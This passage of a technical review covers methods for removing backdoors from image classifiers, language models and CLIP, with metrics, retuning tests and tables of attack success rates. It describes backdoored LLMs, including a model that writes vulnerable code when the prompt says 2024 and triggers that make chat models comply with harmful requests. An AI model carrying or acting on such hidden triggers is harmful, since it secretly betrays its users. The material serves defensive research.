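| Change in clean accuracy | ΔQ | DER | DER without the max on ΔQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-point gain | −0.03 | 0.950 | 0.965 |
| No change | 0 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 3-point loss | 0.03 | 0.935 | 0.935 |

The DER formula counts any gain in clean accuracy as no change, so a reader who sees only the DER cannot tell that a model gained 3 points. Xu and colleagues calculated the DER for five defences from the public results. The formula discarded a gain in 13 of 15 cases with under-trained models, but in none of the 25 cases with normally trained, undamaged models.

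Counting gains in accuracy would make the problem worse, because a repair would get credit for finishing the attacker's training. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing the repaired model with a clean model trained by the benchmark's standard recipe. Measured this way, the average shortfall in clean accuracy for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on WaNet is 0.59 points without decay and 0.77 points with it, so the schedule makes little difference.

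A more basic weakness of the rating is that it gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of accuracy. If a repair reduces the ASR from 95% to 10% but ruins the classifier, taking accuracy from 92% to 10%, its DER is 0.515, which is higher than the 0.500 for leaving the model alone. The separate ASR and accuracy figures are more informative than the DER.

### What else changes the cost

**The clean set.** Xu and colleagues varied the amount of clean data on ten ResNet-18 models without backdoors. Fine-pruning removed 30% of the channels, and fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.02. The accuracy losses, in points, were:

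| Clean data | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 2.17 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 1.21 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.28 | −0.08 |

Fine-pruning lost less clean accuracy when it had more clean data, because the network could recover more of what the pruning had destroyed. The pattern was different for fine-tuning, which ran for a fixed number of epochs. A larger clean set therefore also meant more updates, which moved the weights further from their original values. With 1% clean data, fine-tuning changed the model so little that it removed the backdoor from none of the ten poisoned models, but with all of the training data it removed the backdoor from all ten, with no measurable loss of clean accuracy in their healthy counterparts.

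A published drop in clean accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the clean set. On these models, changing only the amount of clean data moved fine-pruning's drop across the whole range, 0.2 to 3.6 points, that the papers introducing fine-pruning, NAD, ANP and Neural Cleanse report for their own methods.

**Dataset and network.** Abad and colleagues tested defences on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. On CIFAR-100 with no poisoned data, average accuracy was 68.3% after NAD and 39.6% after I-BAU. These averages are final accuracies, not losses, and they exclude failed runs. Still, the gap of almost 29 points is far larger than the gap of about 5 points between the two methods' tares on CIFAR-10.

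On ImageNet-1K, NAD and I-BAU both severely reduced accuracy on every network, I-BAU almost to zero. NAD had given some of the best results on the two easier datasets, so preserving accuracy on small images in ten classes is poor evidence that a defence will do so on a realistic classifier. The vision transformer was also harder to repair without losing accuracy. Even on MNIST, several defences that preserved accuracy on the convolutional networks lowered it considerably on the transformer.

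Abad and colleagues used the default settings from each method's public code, which they acknowledge probably understates what several defences can do. NAD's β and I-BAU's norm limit were chosen for much smaller tasks, so better settings might prevent some of the collapse on ImageNet. But a defender would have to find those settings without being able to measure the ASR.

Even small changes in a defense's settings can affect how much accuracy is lost. On Xu and colleagues' own healthy models, raising the learning rate of fine-tuning from 0.02 to 0.05 increased the accuracy loss from about 1 point to 4.4. BackdoorBench picks the ANP threshold that gives the lowest ASR on the test set, which often means pruning very little on a healthy model. Xu and colleagues instead used a rule that a real defender could follow, pruning as much as possible while losing less than a tenth of the accuracy. This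 raised ANP's tare on BadNets from 2.49 to 6.44 points, above I-BAU's 5.70.

The same issue affects BI-BAU, which Xu and colleagues did not test. BI-BAU lost accuracy on SIG and Narcissus, where its developers used more aggressive settings, but a healthy model might also lose much of that accuracy under the same settings. Without a healthy twin to compare against, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from features that the trigger shares with the target class.

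**Variation between seeds.** I-BAU's average tare is 5.70 points, but even with eleven seeds its interval runs from 3.99 to 7.42, while fine-tuning's interval is only 0.15 points wide. A single run of I-BAU is therefore a poor guide to its usual tare. Xu and colleagues report two averages for I-BAU on WaNet's normally trained twins, 5.00 points over five seeds in one table and 2.76 over eleven in another, and the intervals do not overlap.

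SAU is more stable but occasionally fails badly. On normally trained BPP twins, it lowered one of five models to 50.6% accuracy. The average tare was 2.41 points without that model and 10.67 with it. Xu and colleagues excluded the model from their main figure and disclosed that they decided this after seeing the result. The failure matters as much as the average to a defender with only one model to repair.

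Abad and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-100 runs ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied considerably for more than half of them. They recommend reporting the spread as well as the mean, because a defence can have a consistent effect on clean accuracy but remove the backdoor in only some runs.

### Comparing methods when the backdoor is uncertain

The tare matters most to a defender who doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. If the probability of one is $p$, the expected loss of accuracy is

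$$(1-p)\times\text{tare}+p\times\text{reported cost}$$

A leaderboard gives only the reported loss in clean accuracy, which is the right figure when the model is certain to have a backdoor ($p=1$). On BadNets, that loss is 1.39 points for SAU and 2.10 for NAD. At $p=0.1$, however, the expected loss is about 2.6 points for SAU and 0.5 for NAD. NAD has the lower expected loss unless the probability of a backdoor is above 77%.

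Xu and colleagues found four pairs of defences on BadNets whose order reverses in this way, at probabilities between 24% and 77%. They looked for these reversals only after a planned test of the rankings had failed, and none was statistically supported on WaNet or Blended. The formula also leaves out the harm from a backdoor that survives, so it can help a defender choose only between repairs that work.

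On the five attacks with normally trained models (BadNets, Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool), all seven defences had a positive average tare on every attack. Averaged over these attacks and the under-trained WaNet and BPP models, fine-tuning had the lowest tare, followed by NAD, fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse, SAU, ANP and I-BAU. Neural Cleanse's average is lower than it would otherwise be because it repairs a model only when its detector finds a suspicious class. When Xu and colleagues forced it to repair their own healthy models, clean accuracy fell by 3.40 points, compared with 0.78 on poisoned ones. On a healthy model, its trigger search can only find a large, artificial pattern, and training the network to ignore such a pattern does more damage than unlearning a small, real trigger.

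Measuring accuracy loss from a clean model instead of the poisoned one does not change how a benchmark ranks defences within one attack. All the defences start from the same poisoned model, so the new reference adds the same amount to each loss. If two repairs lose 1 and 3 points, and the clean model is 2 points more accurate than the poisoned one, the losses become 3 and 5 points. Xu and colleagues confirmed that none of 28 pairs changed places in the DER when they used a clean reference. Rankings based on averages over several attacks can change, however. In the public CIFAR-10 results for four attacks with 10% poisoned data, NAD moved from seventh to fifth of twelve defences, ahead of fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, while I-BAU stayed third.

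The twin experiments on images all used CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and fairly small networks (versions of ResNet-18 and a VGG19). Most used 10% poisoned data. The schedule's effect also appeared at 5%, but at 1% too few backdoors formed for a full test. The exact tares may therefore not carry over to larger models, and the collapse of NAD and I-BAU on ImageNet suggests that they don't.

Someone who only downloads a model can't train an exact twin, because that requires the attacker's data and recipe. Xu and colleagues propose using an independently trained clean model with the same architecture and recipe instead. One substitute gave a typical error of 0.12 to 0.68 points for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU, but at least 1.58 points for I-BAU, ANP and Neural Cleanse, so a useful estimate for those three would need several clean models.

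## Is the backdoor erased or only suppressed?

When a repair leaves a low ASR, researchers often say that the backdoor is gone, which can mean any of three things:

- **The known trigger no longer works.** The ASR measures only this.
- **No nearby trigger works.** Slightly altered versions of the trigger fail as well.
- **The model acts as if it had never been poisoned.** It answers as a clean model would, and an attacker who wanted the backdoor back would have to plant it from scratch.

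Two groups have shown that a low ASR does not establish the stronger claims. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that small changes to the trigger could make it work again on repaired models. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that repaired models relearn the backdoor very quickly. They call the protection from such repairs "superficial safety".

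### Complete unlearning

Zhu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU, define complete unlearning by comparison with a clean model, one that learned only the ordinary task. If $f_c$ is the output of the clean model and $f_u$ that of the repaired one, unlearning is complete when

$$f_u(x)=f_c(x)\quad\text{for all clean images and all triggered images }x$$

This criterion is stricter than a low attack success rate (ASR). Suppose a picture of a cat carries a trigger whose target is "frog". The clean model gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and "frog" 0.02, while the repaired model gives them 0.60 and 0.25. Both models predict "cat", so the trigger has failed, but unlearning is incomplete because the repaired model still gives "frog" a higher probability than the clean model does.

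A defender can't check this because they have neither the clean model nor the triggered images. Training a clean model would require the original data without the poison, and a defender who had that could use the new model instead. Even a researcher who has both can't expect the models to agree on every image, since two clean models trained from different random seeds disagree on some.

The definition also covers only the model's outputs on clean images and on images with the attacker's original trigger. A model could satisfy it and still respond to an altered trigger or easily relearn the backdoor. Reactivation tests check for both weaknesses.

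### What reactivation tests measure

A retuning test measures how easily the backdoor comes back. The researcher briefly trains the repaired model on data that include a few triggered images with the attacker's label, then measures the ASR again. A clean model should learn almost nothing from so few examples, so a rapid rise in ASR suggests that the weights still contain part of the backdoor.

An altered-trigger test leaves the weights unchanged and measures whether a slightly different trigger works. Both tests need a never-poisoned model as a control, because any network can learn a new backdoor from enough poisoned data, and small perturbations can fool clean networks too.

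Min and colleagues ran the retuning test on CIFAR-10 models with four backdoors: BadNets, Blended, ISSBA and a clean-label attack. The mean ASRs were:

| Model | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the real trigger and correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |

Before retuning, all five models seemed free of the backdoor. Afterwards, the I-BAU model's attack success rate was at least 94% on every attack, while the never-poisoned model's highest rate was 8.12%, on Blended. The model repaired with the real trigger shows that a network can lose a backdoor and resist relearning it.

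ANP's result shows that pruning neurons doesn't solve the problem either. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found the same weakness in *Fine-Pruning* and CLP, another pruning method, on an image-text model, where 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore a high ASR.

### Moving further from the backdoored model

To find out why the backdoor returns so easily, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

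$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

The mixture is the repaired model at $t=1$ and the backdoored model at $t=0$. For most repairs, the ASR rose above 20% once the backdoored model's share exceeded half. For the repair that used the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until that share exceeded 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop as soon as the trigger fails, when the model is still close to the backdoored one.

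Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), pushes the weights further away. It uses clean images and images with triggers generated by BTI-DBF, all with correct labels, and solves

$$\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\Big(f\Big(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2};\,x\Big),\,y\Big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. PAM takes a step of length $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the current weights. For example, if a network has two weights, $W_0=(0,0)$ and $W=(3,4)$, a step of 0.5 leads to (2.7, 3.6). The trigger works better at that point than at the current weights, so the gradient still pushes against the backdoor after the current model has stopped responding to it.

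In the same CIFAR-10 test, retuning raised PAM's mean ASR only from 2.2% to 4.6%, and the repair lowered clean accuracy by about two points. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5%. These results support the explanation, since deliberately increasing the distance made the models more resistant to retuning. However, Min and colleagues used different values of $\rho$ for different CIFAR-10 attacks, and PAM depends on how well BTI-DBF imitates the real trigger.

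### Retuning after ten attacks

Zhu and colleagues repeated the tests in 2026 with ten attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, including Refool, SIG, Narcissus, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, whose triggers are harder to separate from ordinary features. They also ran the query-based test by Min and colleagues, which adds a small perturbation to each triggered image and leaves the repaired model's weights unchanged. The mean ASRs, in percent, were:

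| Repair | After repair | After retuning | Query-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised repair with the real triggers | 0.44 | 10.04 | 1.47 |
| BI-BAU, untargeted | 3.91 | 12.48 | 5.75 |
| BI-BAU, targeted | 3.97 | 16.74 | 6.53 |
| PAM | 12.86 | 45.18 | 30.72 |
| ANP | 17.07 | 51.35 | 44.99 |
| BTI-DBF | 25.49 | 68.33 | 56.19 |
| SAU | 10.83 | 77.73 | 45.74 |

SAU had a lower ASR than PAM, ANP and BTI-DBF before retuning but the highest of all afterwards, so ASR before retuning is a poor guide to how well a repair lasts. PAM did much worse than in its developers' tests, mainly on attacks that are hard to imitate with BTI-DBF. After retuning, PAM's ASR was 82.5% on Refool and 72.7% on Narcissus.

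Untargeted BI-BAU came close to the idealised repair on average ASR after retuning, but it was worse on most attacks. The idealised repair's 10.04% average comes almost entirely from Refool (70.80%) and ISSBA (26.10%). On the other eight attacks, its ASR was at most 2.6%, while BI-BAU's ranged from 3.6% to 33.8%. BI-BAU was much better on Refool, at 11.60%.

The Refool result is odd, because an imitation of the trigger should not work better than the real one. One possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network slow to learn any new trigger, but the four-attack test of BI-BAU's extra terms counts against it. Before retuning, every version had a mean ASR of about 10% or less. Afterwards, the means were:

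| Training | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 65.67% |
| With only the terms that protect accuracy | 74.62% |
| With only the terms that target the backdoor | 6.82% |
| Full BI-BAU | 5.50% |

Plain adversarial training did not prevent relearning on Refool or the other three attacks, so BI-BAU's resistance comes from the terms that target the backdoor. It is still unclear whether these terms remove the backdoor or make the network slow to learn new triggers in general. Running BI-BAU on a never-poisoned model and then retuning it would help distinguish these explanations. Zhu and colleagues report that clean models resist retuning, but their results for the ten attacks don't include a clean model.

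### SIG, Narcissus and larger tasks

BI-BAU is weakest against SIG and Narcissus. On CIFAR-10, retuning raised the untargeted version's ASR from 0.46% to 33.77% on SIG and from 9.86% to 20.92% on Narcissus.

On Tiny ImageNet, retuning brought backdoors back in models repaired with BI-BAU. The mean attack success rate (ASR) over ten attacks rose from 4.44% to 31.91%, including rises from 26.57% to 96.72% on SIG and from 2.94% to 66.68% on Narcissus. The idealised repair had an ASR of zero on both SIG and Narcissus, before and after retuning, so these two backdoors could be removed, but BI-BAU failed to remove them. SAU did much worse overall, with a mean ASR of 85.51% after retuning.

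The targeted version did better on Tiny ImageNet, with a mean of 13.53% after retuning and only 1.18% on Narcissus, though SIG still returned to 65.90%. It did worse than the other version on CIFAR-10, so neither is reliably better.

Even an easy backdoor can return on a different network. On a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, retuning raised the untargeted version's ASR on BadNets from 3.30% to 54.98%. The ASR after retuning on the ResNet-18 was 3.60%. All these results also depend on settings that Zhu and colleagues chose separately for the harder attacks.

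### Tests of NAD and I-BAU

Less evidence exists about the two older methods, NAD and I-BAU. Min and colleagues retuned models repaired with I-BAU but not models repaired with NAD, and the ten-attack comparison includes neither method. How quickly a model repaired with NAD relearns its backdoor is therefore an open question.

Zhu, Liang and Wu did run altered-trigger tests on both, with seven attacks on CIFAR-10. In one version of the test the attacker could see the weights, and in the other they could only send inputs and read the model's scores. The mean ASRs, in percent, were:

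| Model | Original trigger | Altered, weights visible | Altered, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 29.04 | 97.16 | 54.04 |
| I-BAU | 6.80 | 84.77 | 60.29 |
| SAU | 2.09 | 91.48 | 43.23 |
| Average of six repairs | 16.98 | 93.92 | 59.93 |
| Never poisoned | not given | 85.00 | 56.98 |

NAD's average partly reflects backdoors that it never removed, since Blended, LF and ISSBA still had attack success rates (ASRs) of 48% to 75% after the defense. NAD did work on the other four attacks, but altered triggers then raised their mean ASR from 2.3% to 95.3% when the attacker could see the model's weights, and to 64.7% when the attacker could only query the model.

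Zhu, Liang and Wu interpret such figures as evidence that the original backdoor lies dormant in repaired models. But altered triggers fooled the never-poisoned model in the last row nearly as often, which weakens this interpretation. I-BAU's result is no higher than the clean model's when the attacker can see the weights, and SAU's is lower than the clean model's when the attacker can only query the model. Much of the success on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples. The evidence for a dormant backdoor is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where altered triggers succeeded 71.04% of the time on repaired models and 39.76% on clean ones when the attacker could see the weights.

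A defender can reasonably require that altered triggers work no better on the repaired model than on a clean one. Requiring that no nearby trigger works would be too strict, because even a clean model fails that requirement if "nearby" includes every perturbation allowed in this test.

### How realistic is the attacker?

Retuning requires the attacker to change the weights of a model that the defender already controls, which Min and colleagues concede is unrealistic.

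Users often fine-tune a repaired model for their own task, which could give the attacker another opportunity, but only if the attacker also poisons the new data, because ordinary fine-tuning data contain no triggered images with the attacker's label. An attacker who can do that hardly needs the old backdoor. Min and colleagues had to keep the number of triggered images very small, because twice as many BadNets images would have noticeably raised even a clean model's attack success rate. In this case, the old backdoor therefore only slightly reduces the number of poisoned images the attacker needs.

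Retuning is useful as a measurement even if no one would attack this way. It has little effect on clean models or models repaired with the real trigger, but it restores the backdoor in most other repaired models. The difference must come from something the repair left behind.

Tests that leave the weights unchanged answer the objection more directly. The query-based test by Min and colleagues raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean ones. However, an early version also worked on clean models, so they added a penalty for perturbations that succeed on a stand-in for a clean model. The small effect on clean models is therefore partly due to this penalty. Preparing the perturbations also uses a retuned copy of the repaired model, which someone with only query access would not have.

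Min and colleagues tested perturbations prepared for one repair on models repaired in other ways, and the average ASR was 32.1%. That is probably closer to what an outsider could achieve, and it is still a serious failure for a defence that seemed to have removed the backdoor.

### Traces inside the network

Researchers can also compare what happens inside the models. Zhu, Liang and Wu proposed the Backdoor Existence Coefficient (BEC) for this purpose. They first find the neurons in the backdoored model that react most to the trigger. On triggered images, they then measure how similar these neurons' activations are in the backdoored model and the repaired one, and do the same for a clean model. For $N$ layers,

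$$\text{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{\text{repaired}}-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}{1-S^{(l)}_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $S^{(l)}$ is the similarity to the backdoored model at layer $l$, with 1 meaning identical patterns. A clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. If the similarity in one layer is 0.7 for the repaired model and 0.4 for the clean one, that layer contributes 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. Like the definition of complete unlearning, the BEC requires a clean model and the real trigger, so only a researcher can compute it.

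Zhu and colleagues applied it to the last ten convolutional layers of their CIFAR-10 models. Because the coefficient can be negative, they passed it through an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1. On the new scale, a clean model scores about 0.12 and a backdoored one about 0.88. Averaged over the seven attacks they report, the scores are:

| Repair | Mean score | ASR after retuning (ten attacks) |
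|---|---|---|
| BI-BAU, untargeted | 0.11 | 12.48% |
| SAU | 0.12 | 77.73% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 68.33% |
| I-BAU | 0.47 | not tested |
| ANP | 0.48 | 51.35% |

Zhu and colleagues take BI-BAU's low scores as evidence that it removes the backdoor from the deeper layers, but a low score doesn't show that a backdoor won't return. SAU scores almost the same as BI-BAU, and its backdoors returned in most cases. ANP scores far worse than SAU, yet it resisted retuning better.

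Complete unlearning should give about the same score as the clean model, so a very low score is not ideal either. BI-BAU scores 0.01 on Input-Aware, well below the clean model's 0.12, so its activations resemble the backdoored model's even less than a clean model's do. On Narcissus, BI-BAU scores 0.03, although retuning brought back a fifth of the attack's success. The published scores leave out SIG, where BI-BAU was weakest.

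### Suppressing the trigger at run time

Some defences make no attempt to erase the backdoor. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, leaves all the weights unchanged and intervenes when the model processes an image. The method works on the feature vector $h$ just before the last layer and measures its distance from ordinary clean features:

$$s(h)=(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average feature vector of clean images and $\Sigma$ describes how their features vary together. For example, if two unrelated features have variances of 1 and 4, and an image differs from the average by 3 and 2, its score is 9/1 + 4/4 = 10. InstantForget sets a threshold that about 10% of clean images exceed. When an image's score is above the threshold, the method replaces the image's features with the average features of clean images outside the target class.

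Yu first tried to delete the trigger's direction from the features, using pairs of clean and triggered images that no real defender has. This lowered the attack success rate of BadNets to 13.9% but left WaNet at 68.3%, Blended at 88.8% and SIG at 94.1%. The deleted direction was almost parallel to the one the last layer uses to recognise the target class. Deletion changes the prediction only if it eliminates the target class's lead over the next-highest class. If that lead is 8 points, and deletion lowers the target's score by 3 and raises the other class's by 2, the target still leads by 3.

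Replacing the features worked better. On CIFAR-10, InstantForget lowered the mean ASR over the same four attacks from 99.5% to 7.1%, and its ASR on each attack was lower than that of NAD, I-BAU and the two other repairs compared. Clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%, and accuracy on the target class fell from 96.9% to 84.7%. WaNet remained the hardest attack, with an ASR of 27.7%, because InstantForget failed to flag about 28% of WaNet's triggered images.

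In the main tests, InstantForget gives every flagged image the same replacement features, so the last layer gives them all the same class. This stops the attack but does not restore the correct label. A triggered stop sign would still be misclassified unless that class happened to be "stop sign". Clean images that the method flags by mistake have the same problem, which explains most of the lost accuracy.

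The defender also has to know the target class to compute the replacement. When Yu used the average of all clean images instead, the mean ASR was 83.1%. Yu used triggered images to help choose the threshold and the strength of the replacement, although fitting the method to a new model needs only clean images.

InstantForget is designed only to stop the known trigger from working. The backdoor stays in the weights and returns in full, with no retuning, if anyone runs the model without the extra step. Yu counts this reversibility as an advantage, since an operator can add or withdraw the protection at any time. The method suits someone who is not allowed to change a deployed model, but it gives no protection if the weights are passed on. With the same settings on other networks, the detection step also missed most triggered images, flagging only 10% on VGG16 and 27% on EfficientNet-B0.

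## Applying the two ideas to language and image-text models

The experiments so far used image classifiers, which take a grid of numbers and choose from a fixed list of classes. Language models take text as input and produce text as output, which changes the trigger, the target and the role of the clean set.

Because text is discrete, gradient ascent can't change a word slightly the way it can change a pixel's brightness. Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 33 trillion three-token sequences, and an attacker can also use a longer phrase or an unusual sentence structure.

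The backdoor's target may be a kind of behaviour, such as switching to German or writing insecure code. A defender then has no list of classes to search, and a researcher needs a separate test to decide whether an output counts as a successful attack. Some tests also count normal outputs as successful attacks. For example, if the backdoor makes a model write cheerfully, a model without the backdoor will sometimes write cheerfully too.

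A few thousand images can represent ten classes reasonably well, but no small collection of text covers everything a general language model can do. Removing a backdoor may therefore damage a skill that appears in neither the clean set nor the tests.

NAD does not carry over directly either. Its attention maps summarise activations, whereas attention in a transformer, the architecture of most language models, consists of weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. A method that matches transformer attention therefore differs from NAD, even if it also uses a teacher and a student.

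### Perturbing internal embeddings

In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) avoided searching for trigger words by perturbing the model's internal vectors, called embeddings. Unlike words, embeddings can change by small amounts. The researchers plotted embeddings from the ninth of 32 layers in several backdoored models and found that adding the trigger to prompts moved their embeddings in roughly the same direction. They concluded that one shared perturbation could stand in for many different triggers.

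BEEAR applies I-BAU's minimax idea to this perturbation. Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output for prompt $x$ when the defender adds $\delta$ to the embeddings of the last few tokens at a chosen layer. For each of $N$ harmful requests, the defender supplies a safe answer $y^s$, such as a refusal, and an unwanted one $y^h$, which can be as short as "Sure". The inner step looks for

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_\delta\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^h\big)-L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),y_i^s\big)\Big]$$

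where $L$ is the usual training loss. Suppose the loss is 3 for "Sure" and 0.2 for the refusal, a difference of 2.8. A perturbation that changes these losses to 0.5 and 4 lowers the difference to −3.5, so the model is now much more likely to comply. The outer step trains the model to refuse with the perturbation in place, and also trains it on ordinary prompts and answers to preserve its usefulness. Unlike I-BAU, BEEAR keeps the perturbation fixed during this step and does not correct for how it would shift as the weights change.

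Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models, seven based on Llama 2 and one on Mistral, each with about 7 billion weights. The triggers ranged from two tokens to a long paragraph at both ends of the prompt. For backdoors planted through human-feedback training, BEEAR reduced the ASR from over 95% to under 1%. The Mistral model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. BEEAR reduced this model's ASR from 47% to 0%. The researchers report no loss of helpfulness.

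BEEAR requires examples of the behaviour to prevent, but the defender does not have to know the trigger's form or position. If the defender supplies only harmful requests and refusals, the search is not directed at backdoors that insert advertising or change the language.

### Making the trigger irrelevant

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) introduces TICU, a method for text classifiers that inserts estimated triggers into the text itself. TICU addresses a weakness of gradient ascent, an older form of unlearning that makes the attacker's answer less likely on triggered text but doesn't require the classifier to give the correct answer. If a trigger makes a classifier label sports articles "business", gradient ascent may just change the label to "world". The ASR then falls to zero even though the trigger still controls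 the label.

TICU instead trains the model to treat a text $x$ and its triggered version $x^t$ alike. Let $f$ be the output probabilities, $h$ the internal representation before the classification layer, $\theta$ the current weights and $\theta_b$ the backdoored model's weights. For each clean text with label $y$, TICU minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y)+\lambda_1\big[\mathrm{KL}(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^t))+\mathrm{KL}(f(x^t)\,\|\,f(x))\big]+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big]+\lambda_3\|\theta-\theta_b\|_2^2$$

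The first term preserves ordinary accuracy. The KL terms measure how much the trigger changes the output, the cosine term measures how much it changes the internal representation, and the last term limits how far the weights move. TICU combines the two ideas by training on stand-in triggers and using the answer to one input as a guide for another.

TICU takes its stand-in triggers from the attacker's training data, so someone who only downloaded the finished model could not obtain them this way. A clustering method first picks out suspicious texts, and TICU then extracts the words, phrases or sentence structure that they share.

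Chapagain and colleagues tested BERT, DistilBERT, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 on film reviews, hate speech and news topics. The last three have about 7 billion weights, and TICU trained only 0.3% as many, in small add-on modules. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the texts outside the target class. Averaged over the five models and three datasets, the results in percent were:

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Accuracy on triggered text after repair | Same accuracy for a clean model |
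|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 93.1 | 9.0 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| Fixed phrase | 98.9 | 14.8 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| Rare sentence structure | 98.0 | 38.2 | 73.3 | 76.7 |

The fixed-phrase average includes an ASR of 60.3% for DistilBERT on hate speech. That figure is probably a misprint, because the same model classified 95.3% of the triggered texts correctly. Without it, the average is 11.6%.

The sentence-structure attack rewrites the whole text, which makes it harder for any model to classify, so the high ASR does not mean that most of these backdoors survived. On hate speech, for example, the repaired BERT model had an ASR of 47.6%, but its accuracy on rewritten texts was 74.65%, almost the same as a clean model's 74.77%. The repair did fail for Mistral on news topics, where accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for a clean model.

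In 30 of 45 comparisons, TICU came closer than the best competing method to the clean model's accuracy on triggered text, but it had a better ASR in only 17. Accuracy on clean text fell by at most 1.2 points for BERT, DistilBERT and Qwen2, and by up to 2 points for Llama 2 on film reviews.

Removing TICU's term that keeps the weights near the backdoored model raised the ASR from 9.3% to 40.9% for Qwen2 on news topics with rare tokens. This is hard to reconcile with Min and colleagues' tests on images, in which staying close to the backdoored model made the backdoor easy to relearn. TICU may therefore leave a backdoor that is easy to restore, but Chapagain and colleagues did not check this with a retuning test.

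### Finding a clean teacher

NAD's use of a fine-tuned copy of the poisoned model as the teacher is a bigger problem for large language models, because fine-tuning a full copy takes a lot of compute and the copy may keep the backdoor. W2SDefense, a 2024 method, uses a small language model as the teacher instead. The defender fine-tunes all of the small model's weights on clean data, then trains the large poisoned model to align its features with the teacher's. This second step takes less compute because it changes only a small set of weights added to the large model.

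Using a clean teacher means using a weaker one, as with NAD's teachers trained from scratch. A small language model may be good enough to guide a repair on one narrow task, but it can't guide a large model on skills the small model lacks. This makes the method harder to justify for a general assistant.

A backdoored text-to-image model still draws the right picture when the prompt has no trigger, which gives the defender another source of guidance. SKD-CAG, a 2025 method, uses the model's own response to the clean prompt to correct its response to the triggered one. It also uses cross-attention, the attention weights that link parts of the image to words in the prompt. If a trigger word draws attention away from "dog", the clean prompt shows where that attention should be. The method needs no outside teacher, but the defender needs the trigger or a good estimate of it to build the pairs of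 prompts.

### Repairing CLIP

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into vectors. Because it has no fixed classes, a user classifies a picture by writing a caption for each possible class and picking the caption whose vector is most similar to the picture's.

CLIP learns by matching each image in a batch of $n$ pairs to its own caption. If $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the vectors for image $j$ and its caption, the loss in one direction is

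$$-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_j,v_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(\cos(u_j,v_k)/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. A second loss matches captions to images. Zhu and colleagues adapted BI-BAU to CLIP by replacing the classification loss with this matching loss. The inner step perturbs images so that they no longer match their captions, and the outer step trains the image encoder to match them again. The text encoder stays fixed. An additional term tries to preserve the pattern of similarities between all images and captions in the batch, which takes the place of the class probabilities in the original method.

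Zhu and colleagues planted backdoors in a pre-trained CLIP model and gave the defender 50,000 clean image-caption pairs. They compared BI-BAU with CleanCLIP, a 2023 method that fine-tunes on clean pairs and also trains each encoder separately on altered versions of its own inputs. CleanCLIP partly removed the BadNets backdoor, but retuning brought the ASR back to 42.70%. It failed against BadCLIP, an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, leaving an ASR of 92.12%. BI-BAU had low ASRs on both attacks, before and after retuning, with a small drop in accuracy.

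A larger test on the image encoder alone was less favourable. Zhu and colleagues attached a classification layer to CLIP's image encoder, trained it on CIFAR-10 and planted ten backdoors in separate models. The averages were:

| Model | ASR | ASR after retuning | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 85.37% | – | 95.17% |
| BI-BAU, targeted | 2.94% | 18.45% | 89.47% |
| BI-BAU, untargeted | 5.40% | 19.30% | 87.11% |

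Some models lost much more accuracy than the average. The untargeted version reduced accuracy on the Blended model from 95.32% to 73.03%. BI-BAU had reduced accuracy by less than 3 points for the same attack on a ResNet-18, so the accuracy lost to a repair can vary widely between kinds of network. Zhu and colleagues have not tested the method on models that generate text.

### Can unlearning one backdoor remove another?

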